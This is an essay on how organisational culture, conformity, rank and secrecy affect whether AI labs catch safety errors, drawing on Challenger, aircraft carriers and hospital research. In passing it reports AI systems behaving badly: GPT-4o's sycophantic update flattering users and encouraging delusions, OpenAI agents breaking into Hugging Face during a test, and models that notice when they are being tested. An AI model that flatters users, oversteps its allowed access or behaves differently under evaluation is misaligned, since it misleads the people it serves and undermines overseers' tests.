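Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA's engineering culture required them to prove that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough data on the effects of cold. According to Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, a clear "no-go" below 53°F (12°C) softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". NASA's managers went ahead. One engineer later told investigators that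 he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he wasn't senior enough. Vaughan concludes that people argued fiercely but still followed the usual rules about evidence and rank.

Groupthink is a poor explanation for what happened that night, because the objectors spoke up. The episode also shows why it is hard to diagnose a lab's errors from its messages. Anyone who searches them after an accident will probably find a sentence that reads like a warning, as Boisjoly's memo does. To show that loyalty kept people quiet, or that managers ignored a clear alarm, an investigator would also need to know how colleagues understood the sentence at the time.

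Boisjoly rejected Vaughan's explanation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, because the engineers who opposed this launch had earlier won a two-month delay of another one. The same culture could therefore produce a different decision, and the managers who overruled the engineers could have chosen otherwise.

Disasters are also hard to learn from because we judge the decisions in hindsight. NASA labelled flaws in many other parts "acceptable", and most of them never destroyed a shuttle. If the O-rings had held, the same decisions might have looked like sensible learning from experience. One way to tell sensible learning from a missed warning beforehand is to ask whether anyone understands the cause of the fault. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol knew why the O-ring damage kept happening.

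### Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece and discounted foam as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation board compared the two accidents and concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the first.

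This is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it may seem, because the board used her book for the comparison and employed her as a researcher and writer. Still, people who knew all about the O-rings had again grown used to a recurring fault they did not fully understand.

According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, NASA responded to Challenger by replacing the managers responsible, recording all anomalies to track them over time, and including engineers at every level of pre-launch review. It also set up a central safety office, but without the direct authority the commission had asked for. Safety staff at each NASA centre still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Later budget and political decisions undermined other improvements.

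NASA applied only part of this lesson, and outside pressures reversed some of the changes it made, so Columbia doesn't prove that organisations can't learn it. But the accident does suggest that telling people about an earlier disaster is not enough. The next fault will look different, and anyone who has watched it do no harm for years will have a reason to think that this one is safe.

### A model in which agreement pays

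The Challenger engineers went along with a decision they had argued against. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added this gap between belief and action to the bandit model. Their simulated researchers share results and update their beliefs as before, but when they choose between options A and B, they also gain something from doing what their neighbours did in the previous round. Each researcher values option A at:

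k × (a − b) + estimated success rate of A

Here a and b are the numbers of neighbours who last chose A and B, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. For option B, a and b change places. When k is zero, the researcher picks the option that looks better.

Suppose Petra thinks method B finds 60% of hidden flaws and method A finds 50%. Her three colleagues all used A last week, and k is 0.02. If she sees everyone, A is worth 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 to her and B is worth 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54, so she uses A. If she sits in the circle and sees only two of them, A is worth 0.54 and B is worth 0.56, so she uses B. In both cases she believes B is better, but she produces new evidence about it only in the circle.

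In simulations of ten researchers on random networks, option B succeeded 55% of the time and option A 50%. Groups with no wish to conform correctly agreed on B in 96% of runs, but when k was 0.1, everyone ended up choosing B in only 55% of runs. Conformity did more harm when there were more options. With five options and a k of 0.5, groups settled on the best one 19% of the time, compared with more than 88% without conformity.

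These groups also looked more united than they were. When k was 1, all ten researchers acted alike in 99% of runs, but they both acted alike and held the same belief in only about 16%. Someone counting how many staff at a lab use a safety test could easily mistake matching behavior for agreement.

The shape of the network mattered more once people wanted to conform. With k at 0.1, everyone ended up using B in 87% of runs on the cycle, but in 57% on the wheel. A person in the cycle with one neighbour using A and another using B feels equal pressure from both, so they choose based on the evidence. The person at the hub of the wheel has the most influence but also faces the most pressure. The model doesn't allow for someone like a lab's chief executive, who may influence everyone without feeling much pressure in return.

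Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated clustered networks, in which two tightly connected groups share a single link. When the wish to conform was strong enough, one group stayed with A and the other with B in a quarter to a half of runs. The person in the A group with the outside link learned from the other group's results that B was better, but kept using A because everyone nearby did. A safety team could have the same problem if only one member followed another lab's work. That member might learn about a better test, but it would help only if somebody on the team ran it.

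Conformity did less harm when one option was much better than the other. In a complete network, it could even help by keeping minority opinions alive for longer, provided that people sometimes ignored their neighbours and acted on their own beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor treat the general harm from conformity as a robust result and most of their other findings as possibilities. The researchers in their model never conceal a result, so it explains why Petra might stop using B, but not why Ines keeps a strange transcript to herself.

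### The argument about AI labs

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) connects loyalty to a mission with boldness, arguing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even challenge the US government. Anthropic described its model Mythos Preview as too dangerous for public release, then two months later released Fable, a version with safeguards. Thompson finds the company's actions understandable, and thinks it stands out for how it justifies them. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) is more critical, objecting that AI leaders admit a sizable chance of catastrophe but carry on because they think they can race more safely than their competitors.

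Both arguments recall Janis's symptom of taking the group's morality for granted. The licence would lead to safety errors, rather than just bold risks taken knowingly, if it changed how staff read evidence. For example, they might dismiss an odd result because they trust that people as careful as themselves would have caught anything serious. A company's public conduct can't show whether this happens inside it.

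Staff at Anthropic do speak about danger in general. In *'Gambling with our lives'*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported that a researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone, and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. However, it may be easier to give such a warning at a company whose leaders also talk about catastrophe than to tell a friend, four days before a release, that her test is worthless.

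Other writers apply Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text for a model to read. Willison worries that people will not take the weakness seriously until it causes spectacular harm. He describes normalisation of deviance as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. This reading is common but differs from what Vaughan found at NASA. If a lab's staff follow every protocol while their idea of acceptable behaviour shifts, checking for rule violations won't reveal the problem.

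Some recent events could be examples of normalisation. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that labs have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally. This would be normalisation if staff had once considered those safeguards necessary and then stopped worrying because nothing went wrong. The labs could also have knowingly accepted the risk. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, details of many other episodes emerged. A string of similar incidents resembles the O-ring record, but staff could have grown used to these episodes only if they had noticed them.

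### How far the comparison with NASA holds

Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. Engineers could inspect the boosters after a flight and measure how far hot gas had eroded each O-ring seal. AI labs work with new models every few months, so staff have less time to get used to a fault in any one of them. They may also have nothing to measure, because a model's undetected misbehavior leaves no physical damage to inspect.

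People can get used to a type of fault, or to a weak method of testing, over many models. Suppose staff find that each new model notices tests slightly more often than the last. They adjust the tests, release the model and see no disaster. By the fifth release this may feel like a routine limitation, although the earlier models' good conduct is weak evidence of how a more capable one will behave. Before the Challenger launch, NASA had more relevant precedents, because its earlier flights used the same joint design, but they were still a poor guide to how the joint would perform on an unusually cold morning.

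Comparing each model with the previous one makes warning signs easier to miss. Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to an earlier model was useful, but small changes can add up. If a harmful behaviour became 20% more common with each release and staff called every increase "comparable", it would be more than four times as common after eight releases. A fixed limit would expose the change, as long as nobody raised it.

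METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment. The companies may update these policies as they learn more. Some updates will correct real mistakes, just as some of NASA's waivers may have been justified. It would help if a lab had to state what it had learned about the cause of a problem before relaxing a rule, and could not just cite another release without an accident.

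A more formal sequence of tests wouldn't be enough by itself. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* presents NASA's step-by-step testing before the Moon landing as an example for AI developers and Challenger as a warning. Yet the shuttle's O-rings went through a four-level review before every flight. The reviewers at the top relied on the project engineers' analysis, and the engineers had already decided that the O-ring damage was acceptable.

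## The view that a close-knit culture catches more errors

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying a few organisations that work with dangerous equipment every day but rarely have a serious accident. They called these high-reliability organisations. The people they watched shared a strong culture, talked constantly and corrected one another as they worked. If groups like these catch mistakes that looser groups would miss, a lab's closeness could be one of its better protections.

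The possible benefit is large. Reason (1997), a psychologist of human error, reported that in 1995 a passenger's chance of being in a fatal airline accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best. Reason accepted that money played a part in this 42-fold difference but thought safety culture explained most of it. The figures can't show that, since an airline with a poor culture may also fly to worse airports and have laxer regulators. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) notes that people commonly use "safety culture" both to explain accidents and as a recipe for preventing them. Observing how people in such cultures handle mistakes provides better evidence.

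### Acting alone on shared premises

The psychologist Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers, set out the theory in a 1987 article. People who run a nuclear reactor can't learn by trial and error, because the first error might destroy it. According to AHRQ PSNet's 2019 summary, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, Weick argued that people need to match the complexity of the systems they run, partly through better communication and more delegation.

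But delegation is risky if everyone decides differently. Rules can coordinate people, but no one can write a rule for every surprise. Weick's answer was to train people until they reason from the same assumptions, and then let them act without close supervision. Denison (1989) traces the general idea partly to Weick and describes it as control through values that people have made their own.

Suppose an engineer at a lab notices late at night that a model in training has opened files it was never given, and no rule covers the case. If everyone at the lab assumes that unexplained access is a reason to stop, she stops the run, and the colleague who finds it stopped in the morning understands why. Without that shared assumption, she might spend the night looking for a manager while the run continues.

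Shared premises also affect what people overlook. In 1978 the sociologist Barry Turner wrote, in what he admitted was a caricature, that organisations coordinate their decision-makers by getting them to "all neglect the same kinds of considerations". *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history of the field by Roberts, one of its founders, includes the remark among the ideas that Weick and others drew on. Weick thought that a team whose members see things differently notices more than a team of similar people. His argument therefore gives a lab good reason to agree on when to stop and whom to tell, but much less reason to agree on what a model is likely to do.

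### On the flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described life on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They followed two ships, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. The crews, many of them about twenty years old, launched and landed jets on a short, moving runway among running engines and live bombs.

The researchers expected a strict military hierarchy, but found that the crew worked more like equals during flights. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority to halt flights immediately, and a duty to do so when something looked wrong. Officers might criticise the decision afterwards, but they didn't punish sailors for mistaken halts, and often publicly congratulated those who had been right.

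Crew members also checked each other's work constantly. A landing jet catches a cable attached to machinery that sailors must set for that aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened as others called out and repeated the settings. Experienced listeners paid little attention to the words but reacted almost instantly to anything that didn't fit the usual pattern. By April 1987, one of the carriers, the *Enterprise*, had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error.

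Those records leave out wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, because the Navy classed them as "nonreportable". The ship's history shows that few errors got through, but it can't show how many the crew caught, or whether a less close-knit crew would have caught fewer. Readers have to rely on what the researchers saw on both questions.

The crews were close in some ways but not in others. They trained together, shared a specialised language and talked almost constantly, and anyone who strayed too far from the norms soon became an outsider. But almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover made the ship safer, because people were always teaching and newcomers kept questioning old routines. Long-serving petty officers, who moved between similar ships, preserved practical knowledge. Officers from different units also argued over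 each day's flight plan, and each resisted demands that would put their own unit at risk.

The same culture had a weakness higher up the chain of command. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that hated to admit it wasn't ready until the situation was already dangerous. To save money, it cut two weeks from one carrier's training, and the crew had to finish learning during a difficult exercise, at visibly greater risk. Sailors had the right to halt a landing, but that didn't give them the right to delay a deployment. Similarly, it may be much easier for a lab to stop one training run than to postpone a release.

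Cross-checking also works best when people know what the right answer looks like. If five listeners each independently notice 60% of wrong settings, together they will miss only about one in a hundred. But if someone has told all five the wrong weight for the aircraft, they will approve the wrong setting every time. Carrier-style checks could have caught the misconfiguration that connected hacking exercises to the internet, if one person had been required to read out the network settings and another to confirm them. They would not have helped Ines's team, because its members all searched transcripts for the same words.

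Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the conclusions of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The main obstacle to applying the carrier findings to AI may be that a carrier crew repeats a task the Navy has practised for decades, whereas staff testing a new model often have to work out what a safe result would be.

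### Why better-led wards recorded more errors

Research in hospitals has looked more closely at whether people report mistakes. In the early 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer drug errors. She found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a guide to her 1996 paper on the results.

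Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied. Units whose staff gave the nurse manager high marks for coaching tended to have more errors, as did units whose staff gave high marks to the quality of relationships. Both rank correlations were 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

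Her explanation was that investigators can count only the errors that come to light. If a friendly ward makes 20 errors and reveals 80% of them, while a frightened ward makes 30 and reveals 20%, the friendly ward's record shows 16 errors and the frightened ward's shows 6. The frightened ward looks safer even though it made more errors.

Several details support this explanation. The pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error counts, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, but one unit was clearly out of place. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance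 in so small a sample.

With only eight units, though, even the strong correlations are uncertain. A direct survey measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with error rates, 0.55, which was not statistically significant by the paper's standard. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so the study doesn't show that open units are safer. Later researchers found fewer reported errors on nursing units where staff routinely discussed and analysed mistakes, especially if they also trusted their manager. That is more encouraging, because trust should make people report a larger share of their errors, so fewer reports probably mean fewer actual errors.

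The differences between units existed within a single hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson says that they are differences between small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, and depend heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. In one of the harsher units, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." An AI lab may likewise have one team that discusses its failures freely and another that hides them, so general claims about the lab's culture, good or bad, could be wrong about the relevant team.

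### Psychological safety is different from closeness

The openness Edmondson had noticed in some units became known as psychological safety, the shared belief that people can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without suffering for it. The 1996 paper doesn't use the term. She developed the idea in 1999 and distinguished it from cohesion, noting that members of a cohesive group may be less willing to challenge each other.

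Ines's team, where she keeps quiet about the strange transcript, is close but not psychologically safe. A contractor who barely knows anyone might feel safe raising it if the team leader had thanked the last person who delayed a release.

In a 2017 meta-analysis, Frazier and colleagues combined results from 136 samples of workers and teams and found that people who felt psychologically safe tended to share more information, learn more and perform better. The link with performance remained after they accounted for related factors, such as a good relationship with the boss. Much of this evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily rule out that success also makes a team feel safe. The findings also don't show that a lab can get these benefits by making its staff more alike or more loyal.

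### The labs' case for a shared mission

Lab leaders often say that a common purpose makes their work safer. In its published values, Anthropic writes that its mission "engenders trust and collaboration" and that "none of us are bystanders". This is close to Weick's idea of people who act without waiting for an order. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, said it was more serious than outsiders might expect, partly because the stakes feel so high to the people there. Both accounts reflect how people at the labs see themselves, and a company also has commercial reasons to publish an attractive list of values.

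The argument behind such statements starts from the idea that people who fear a model could cause a catastrophe have a strong motive to look for signs of trouble. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* introduces a 1999 paper by Weick and two colleagues, who identified a preoccupation with failure as one of the habits that help people in reliable organisations keep noticing problems. A lab full of worried people should already have that habit. But worry also directs attention, so researchers who fear that a model is plotting against them may read thousands of transcripts for signs of it and never check whether a filter is switched on.

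The argument also assumes that trust makes people more willing to report bad news. Edmondson's study supports this if trust means confidence in how the manager will react, not confidence that careful colleagues must already have checked the work.

Low turnover is the weakest part of the case for a close-knit culture. Staff who stay for years remember why the lab dropped an old test and which odd result turned out to matter. But on the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, a small group of veterans held such knowledge while nearly everyone else moved on, and the researchers warned that stability and routine lead to complacency. A lab might need both some people who stay and a steady supply of people who ask why it does things the way it does.

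Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and believes that Anthropic could play an important role in such a disaster. He joined because labs can do some things more easily than outsiders can. They can study the most advanced models and publish what they learn, show alarming behaviour to the public and to officials, set an example of careful testing, and support regulation. He also wanted to see what his own plans for making AI safe would look like in practice, and to work with many colleagues who shared his concerns.

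Carlsmith grants a long list of costs:

- Gathering so many safety-minded people at one company may lead to groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise it.
- The company may be an echo chamber, and he thinks people readily absorb the views around them.
- A salary and shares in the company could discourage him from pushing for anything that would hurt its business.
- He needs approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, and social pressure may limit what else he says.
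- Outsiders may take his decision to join as a stronger endorsement than he intends.

He had also heard complaints that people at Anthropic were overconfident about how much the company would prioritize safety over commercial incentives, and that its leaders encouraged this overconfidence. He found the complaints hard to judge from outside and planned to see for himself.

To protect his judgement, Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Having published many of his opinions before he joined also helped. These are sensible precautions for an established writer, but a researcher whose first job is at a lab has no such record to compare later views with and perhaps few friends outside the field. Carlsmith's argument is also mainly a reason for worried people to work at labs. It doesn't show that being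 close to each other helps them catch more errors, and most of the drawbacks he lists might lead them to catch fewer.

### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

An organisation with few accidents may have had many close calls. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, draws on archives to document a series of near-disasters in America's nuclear forces. These forces had seemed a good candidate for high reliability because they had money, constant training, strict discipline and intensely loyal members, and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

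During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the alarm give the signal for take-off. Pilots were preparing to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons when someone drove a car onto the runway to stop them. The linked alarms were meant to make the bases safer, and nobody had noticed the wiring fault until that night.

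Sagan tested the Berkeley researchers' ideas against those of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off another. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's description of the more hopeful Berkeley side, which believed that a well-run organisation can make up for human failings but did not assume that people are perfectly rational. Part of his reply was that the intense training and discipline that make people dependable can also make them protective of their institution, so that they keep its problems secret, dismiss outside experts and sometimes cover up safety failures. Loyal staff may then correct a dangerous fault without letting anyone else learn from it.

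A strong culture can also fail quickly. The submarine USS *Greeneville* belonged to the same navy as the carriers on which any sailor could stop a landing. In 2001 it surfaced beneath a Japanese ship, the *Ehime Maru*, sinking the ship and killing nine people. Crew members whose jobs required them to question their commander's actions had not done so. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, describes a culture that went from high reliability to low within hours.

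Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied to Sagan in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that his group had described how a few unusual organisations worked and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. Roberts later conceded that most studies in the field begin by picking organisations that seem reliable, which makes it hard to know whether failed organisations had the same habits. Roberts also acknowledged that the first studies covered only parts of larger organisations, whose history the researchers knew little about, and suspects that they therefore missed routines that had outlived their purpose. Roberts illustrates this with a probably invented story about a gun crew in which one soldier always stood aside with his fist clenched, a practice left over from the First World War, when someone had to hold the horses.

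Sagan's evidence has a similar limitation, because he could not compare the real nuclear force with a less loyal one. A looser organisation might have had more close calls, or worse ones. His archival research does show that a clean accident record can hide serious faults, which weakens any argument that a lab's culture is good because the lab has had no disasters.

### What the culture has to reward

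Neither dedication nor closeness makes people report what they find. Anita Tucker and Edmondson later studied nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for good nursing, where something went wrong about once per nurse per hour. The nurses were skilled and committed, but 93% of the time they fixed the immediate problem and carried on. For example, they might take missing supplies from the next unit. Only 7% of responses went further, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted telling anyone who might be able to do something about the cause. The nurses considered it a weakness to ask for help and rude to bother busy colleagues with a complaint.

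A helpful engineer at a lab could easily do the same. She finds that a safety test crashes on long transcripts, shortens the transcripts and gets a clean result by the deadline. Her colleagues are grateful, and nobody learns that the test has never covered long conversations. The team would have caught the error if it had valued hearing about the crash as much as getting the test to run.

Whether a close-knit group catches more errors depends on what its members respect. Shared assumptions help if one of them is that anyone may stop the work, and loyalty helps if colleagues see a warning as a loyal act. If members mainly respect people for agreeing and delivering on time, their closeness will lead them to reassure each other instead.

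False alarms are the hardest case. Suppose researchers speak up whenever they think there is a 20% chance that an odd result means a model is dangerous. About four in five of their warnings will be wrong, and some will delay a release for nothing. If a lab thanks only those who turn out to be right, its staff will learn to wait until they are nearly certain. The carriers protected sailors who halted a landing by mistake, but a mistaken halt cost them far less than a postponed release would cost a lab.

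## The view that money, rank and secrecy matter more than cohesion

On this view, safety errors survive in an AI lab because managers overrule the people who notice them, because those people are afraid to speak, or because the people who could catch them are not shown the evidence. How alike the staff are, or how much they like each other, makes little difference. A sailor on an aircraft carrier who sees something wrong can stop the landing, but a tester at an AI lab usually has to persuade someone more senior, who may also be thinking about revenue or a rival's launch.

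### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

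The fault came from training. OpenAI uses reward signals to score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

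Before the launch, staff checked the update in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test: a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers: experienced staff talk to the model at length | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations: mostly tests for harm by malicious users | No test for sycophancy |

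Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. None of that research had yet led to a pre-launch check. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people had a bad feeling about it, and it chose to launch.

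The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) had criticised this account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one of 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. Without the longer account, outsiders would probably have assumed that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything odd. It is similarly hard to work out how often labs overrule warnings, because a lab can usually choose whether to mention them.

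### Why the good results won

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured users' approval, which had helped teach the model to flatter. If people liked 70% of a model's honest answers and 80% of its flattering ones, a trial with 5,000 ratings of each version would clearly favor the flattering model, and a larger trial would only make the managers more certain. The expert testers used a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, so their impressions were worth more than their small number suggests.

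OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted that the testers had noticed a problem its measurements missed. So some people inside the company had doubts before the launch, but it went ahead. Their dissent was weak, though. OpenAI's account mentions no one who argued against the launch, and a tester who dislikes a model's tone isn't necessarily warning that it might encourage someone's delusions.

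It is also unclear how much money influenced the launch. OpenAI said it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and did not mention revenue. But a company whose users can easily leave has a commercial reason to care what they like, so financial pressure could have influenced what OpenAI chose to measure long before anyone met to discuss this update. Alternatively, the staff may have learned to trust numbers over impressions. NASA's managers did something similar the night before the Challenger launch.

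OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. Until then it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, though someone senior still has to decide when those doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

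### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Rank also gives a company power over people who object. On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

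OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broke "the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct. A week later, after the researchers had replied in public, OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not publish the details. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

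The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to the groups that oversee safety at the company, wrote that they had acted within its working norms at the time. They answered for each person separately:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation was without precedent, and that the company was still developing its policies while he worked on it.
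- Wang says that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

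All three also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but nobody at OpenAI had raised that allegation with them.

The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may be closer than they seem. A company can want an employee to talk to an outside evaluator and still object to something he told it. The dispute is then whether the limits were clear when he spoke. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say it was making up the relevant ones as it went along. Dated copies of those policies, and the messages in question, would do much to settle this. Each side has an obvious interest in its own version, although a company may also have legal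 reasons for not discussing former staff in public.

The researchers worry more about the people still at OpenAI. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and were discouraging the open disagreement that had been part of the culture. The dismissals could have this effect whoever is right about them. A colleague of Korbak's might want to tell an outside evaluator about a worrying transcript. If she doesn't know what he did wrong, she can't tell whether contacting the evaluator would be a breach, so she may decide not to. She could tell if OpenAI had a good reason and explained it.

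The evidence that people really have gone quiet comes from the three researchers, who had already left. There was plenty of open disagreement, at least before the dismissals. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut METR's access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company denied abandoning its safety commitment.

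Both sides say they are defending trust. OpenAI means that it must be able to rely on staff to protect information, while Korbak and colleagues mean that safety researchers must be able to talk freely to each other and to outsiders. A lab needs some of both, since letting anyone share the details of a dangerous model would be reckless. But the more a lab values discretion, the more easily someone can mistake a warning for disloyalty.

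OpenAI's earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024 led to a similar argument. Aschenbrenner had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers, which he called "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He had already received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security, and he says the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. He also says interviewers asked him about his team's loyalty to the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has denied that raising security concerns led to his departure.

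### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

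Anthropic had included similar promises in some severance agreements, though it did not tie them to vested equity. In July 2024 one of its founders said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

In June 2024, current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and little obligation to share what they know about the risks of their systems. The employees asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also thought whistleblower protections were too narrow because they mostly covered illegal acts. Newer laws have partly closed that gap.

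Dropping the non-disparagement clause helped people who had left, but a lab can also restrict what its current staff publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for advanced AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. He also expected people to take his warnings more seriously once he left the industry, because they often dismiss warnings from a company as hype.

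### How careful people can make up a careless company

Some critics of the labs argue that a company can act irresponsibly even if every person in it is responsible. In their example, a lab can go slowly, with a 30% chance of going bankrupt, or race, with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the company. The shares would be worthless after either outcome, so anyone who considered only their value would choose to race. Most employees, if they could choose for everyone, would go slowly.

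Those employees may still end up helping the company race. Suppose a hundred engineers would all rather go slowly. If sixty refused to work on the next model, the company couldn't build it. But if only one refuses, the company replaces her, the launch slips by a week, and she loses her salary and unvested equity. So each of them carries on and hopes that others will refuse. The company doesn't have to threaten anybody. It may not even have to dismiss its critics, because people whose work gets little money or attention often leave voluntarily, and the next people it hires will tend to mind less.

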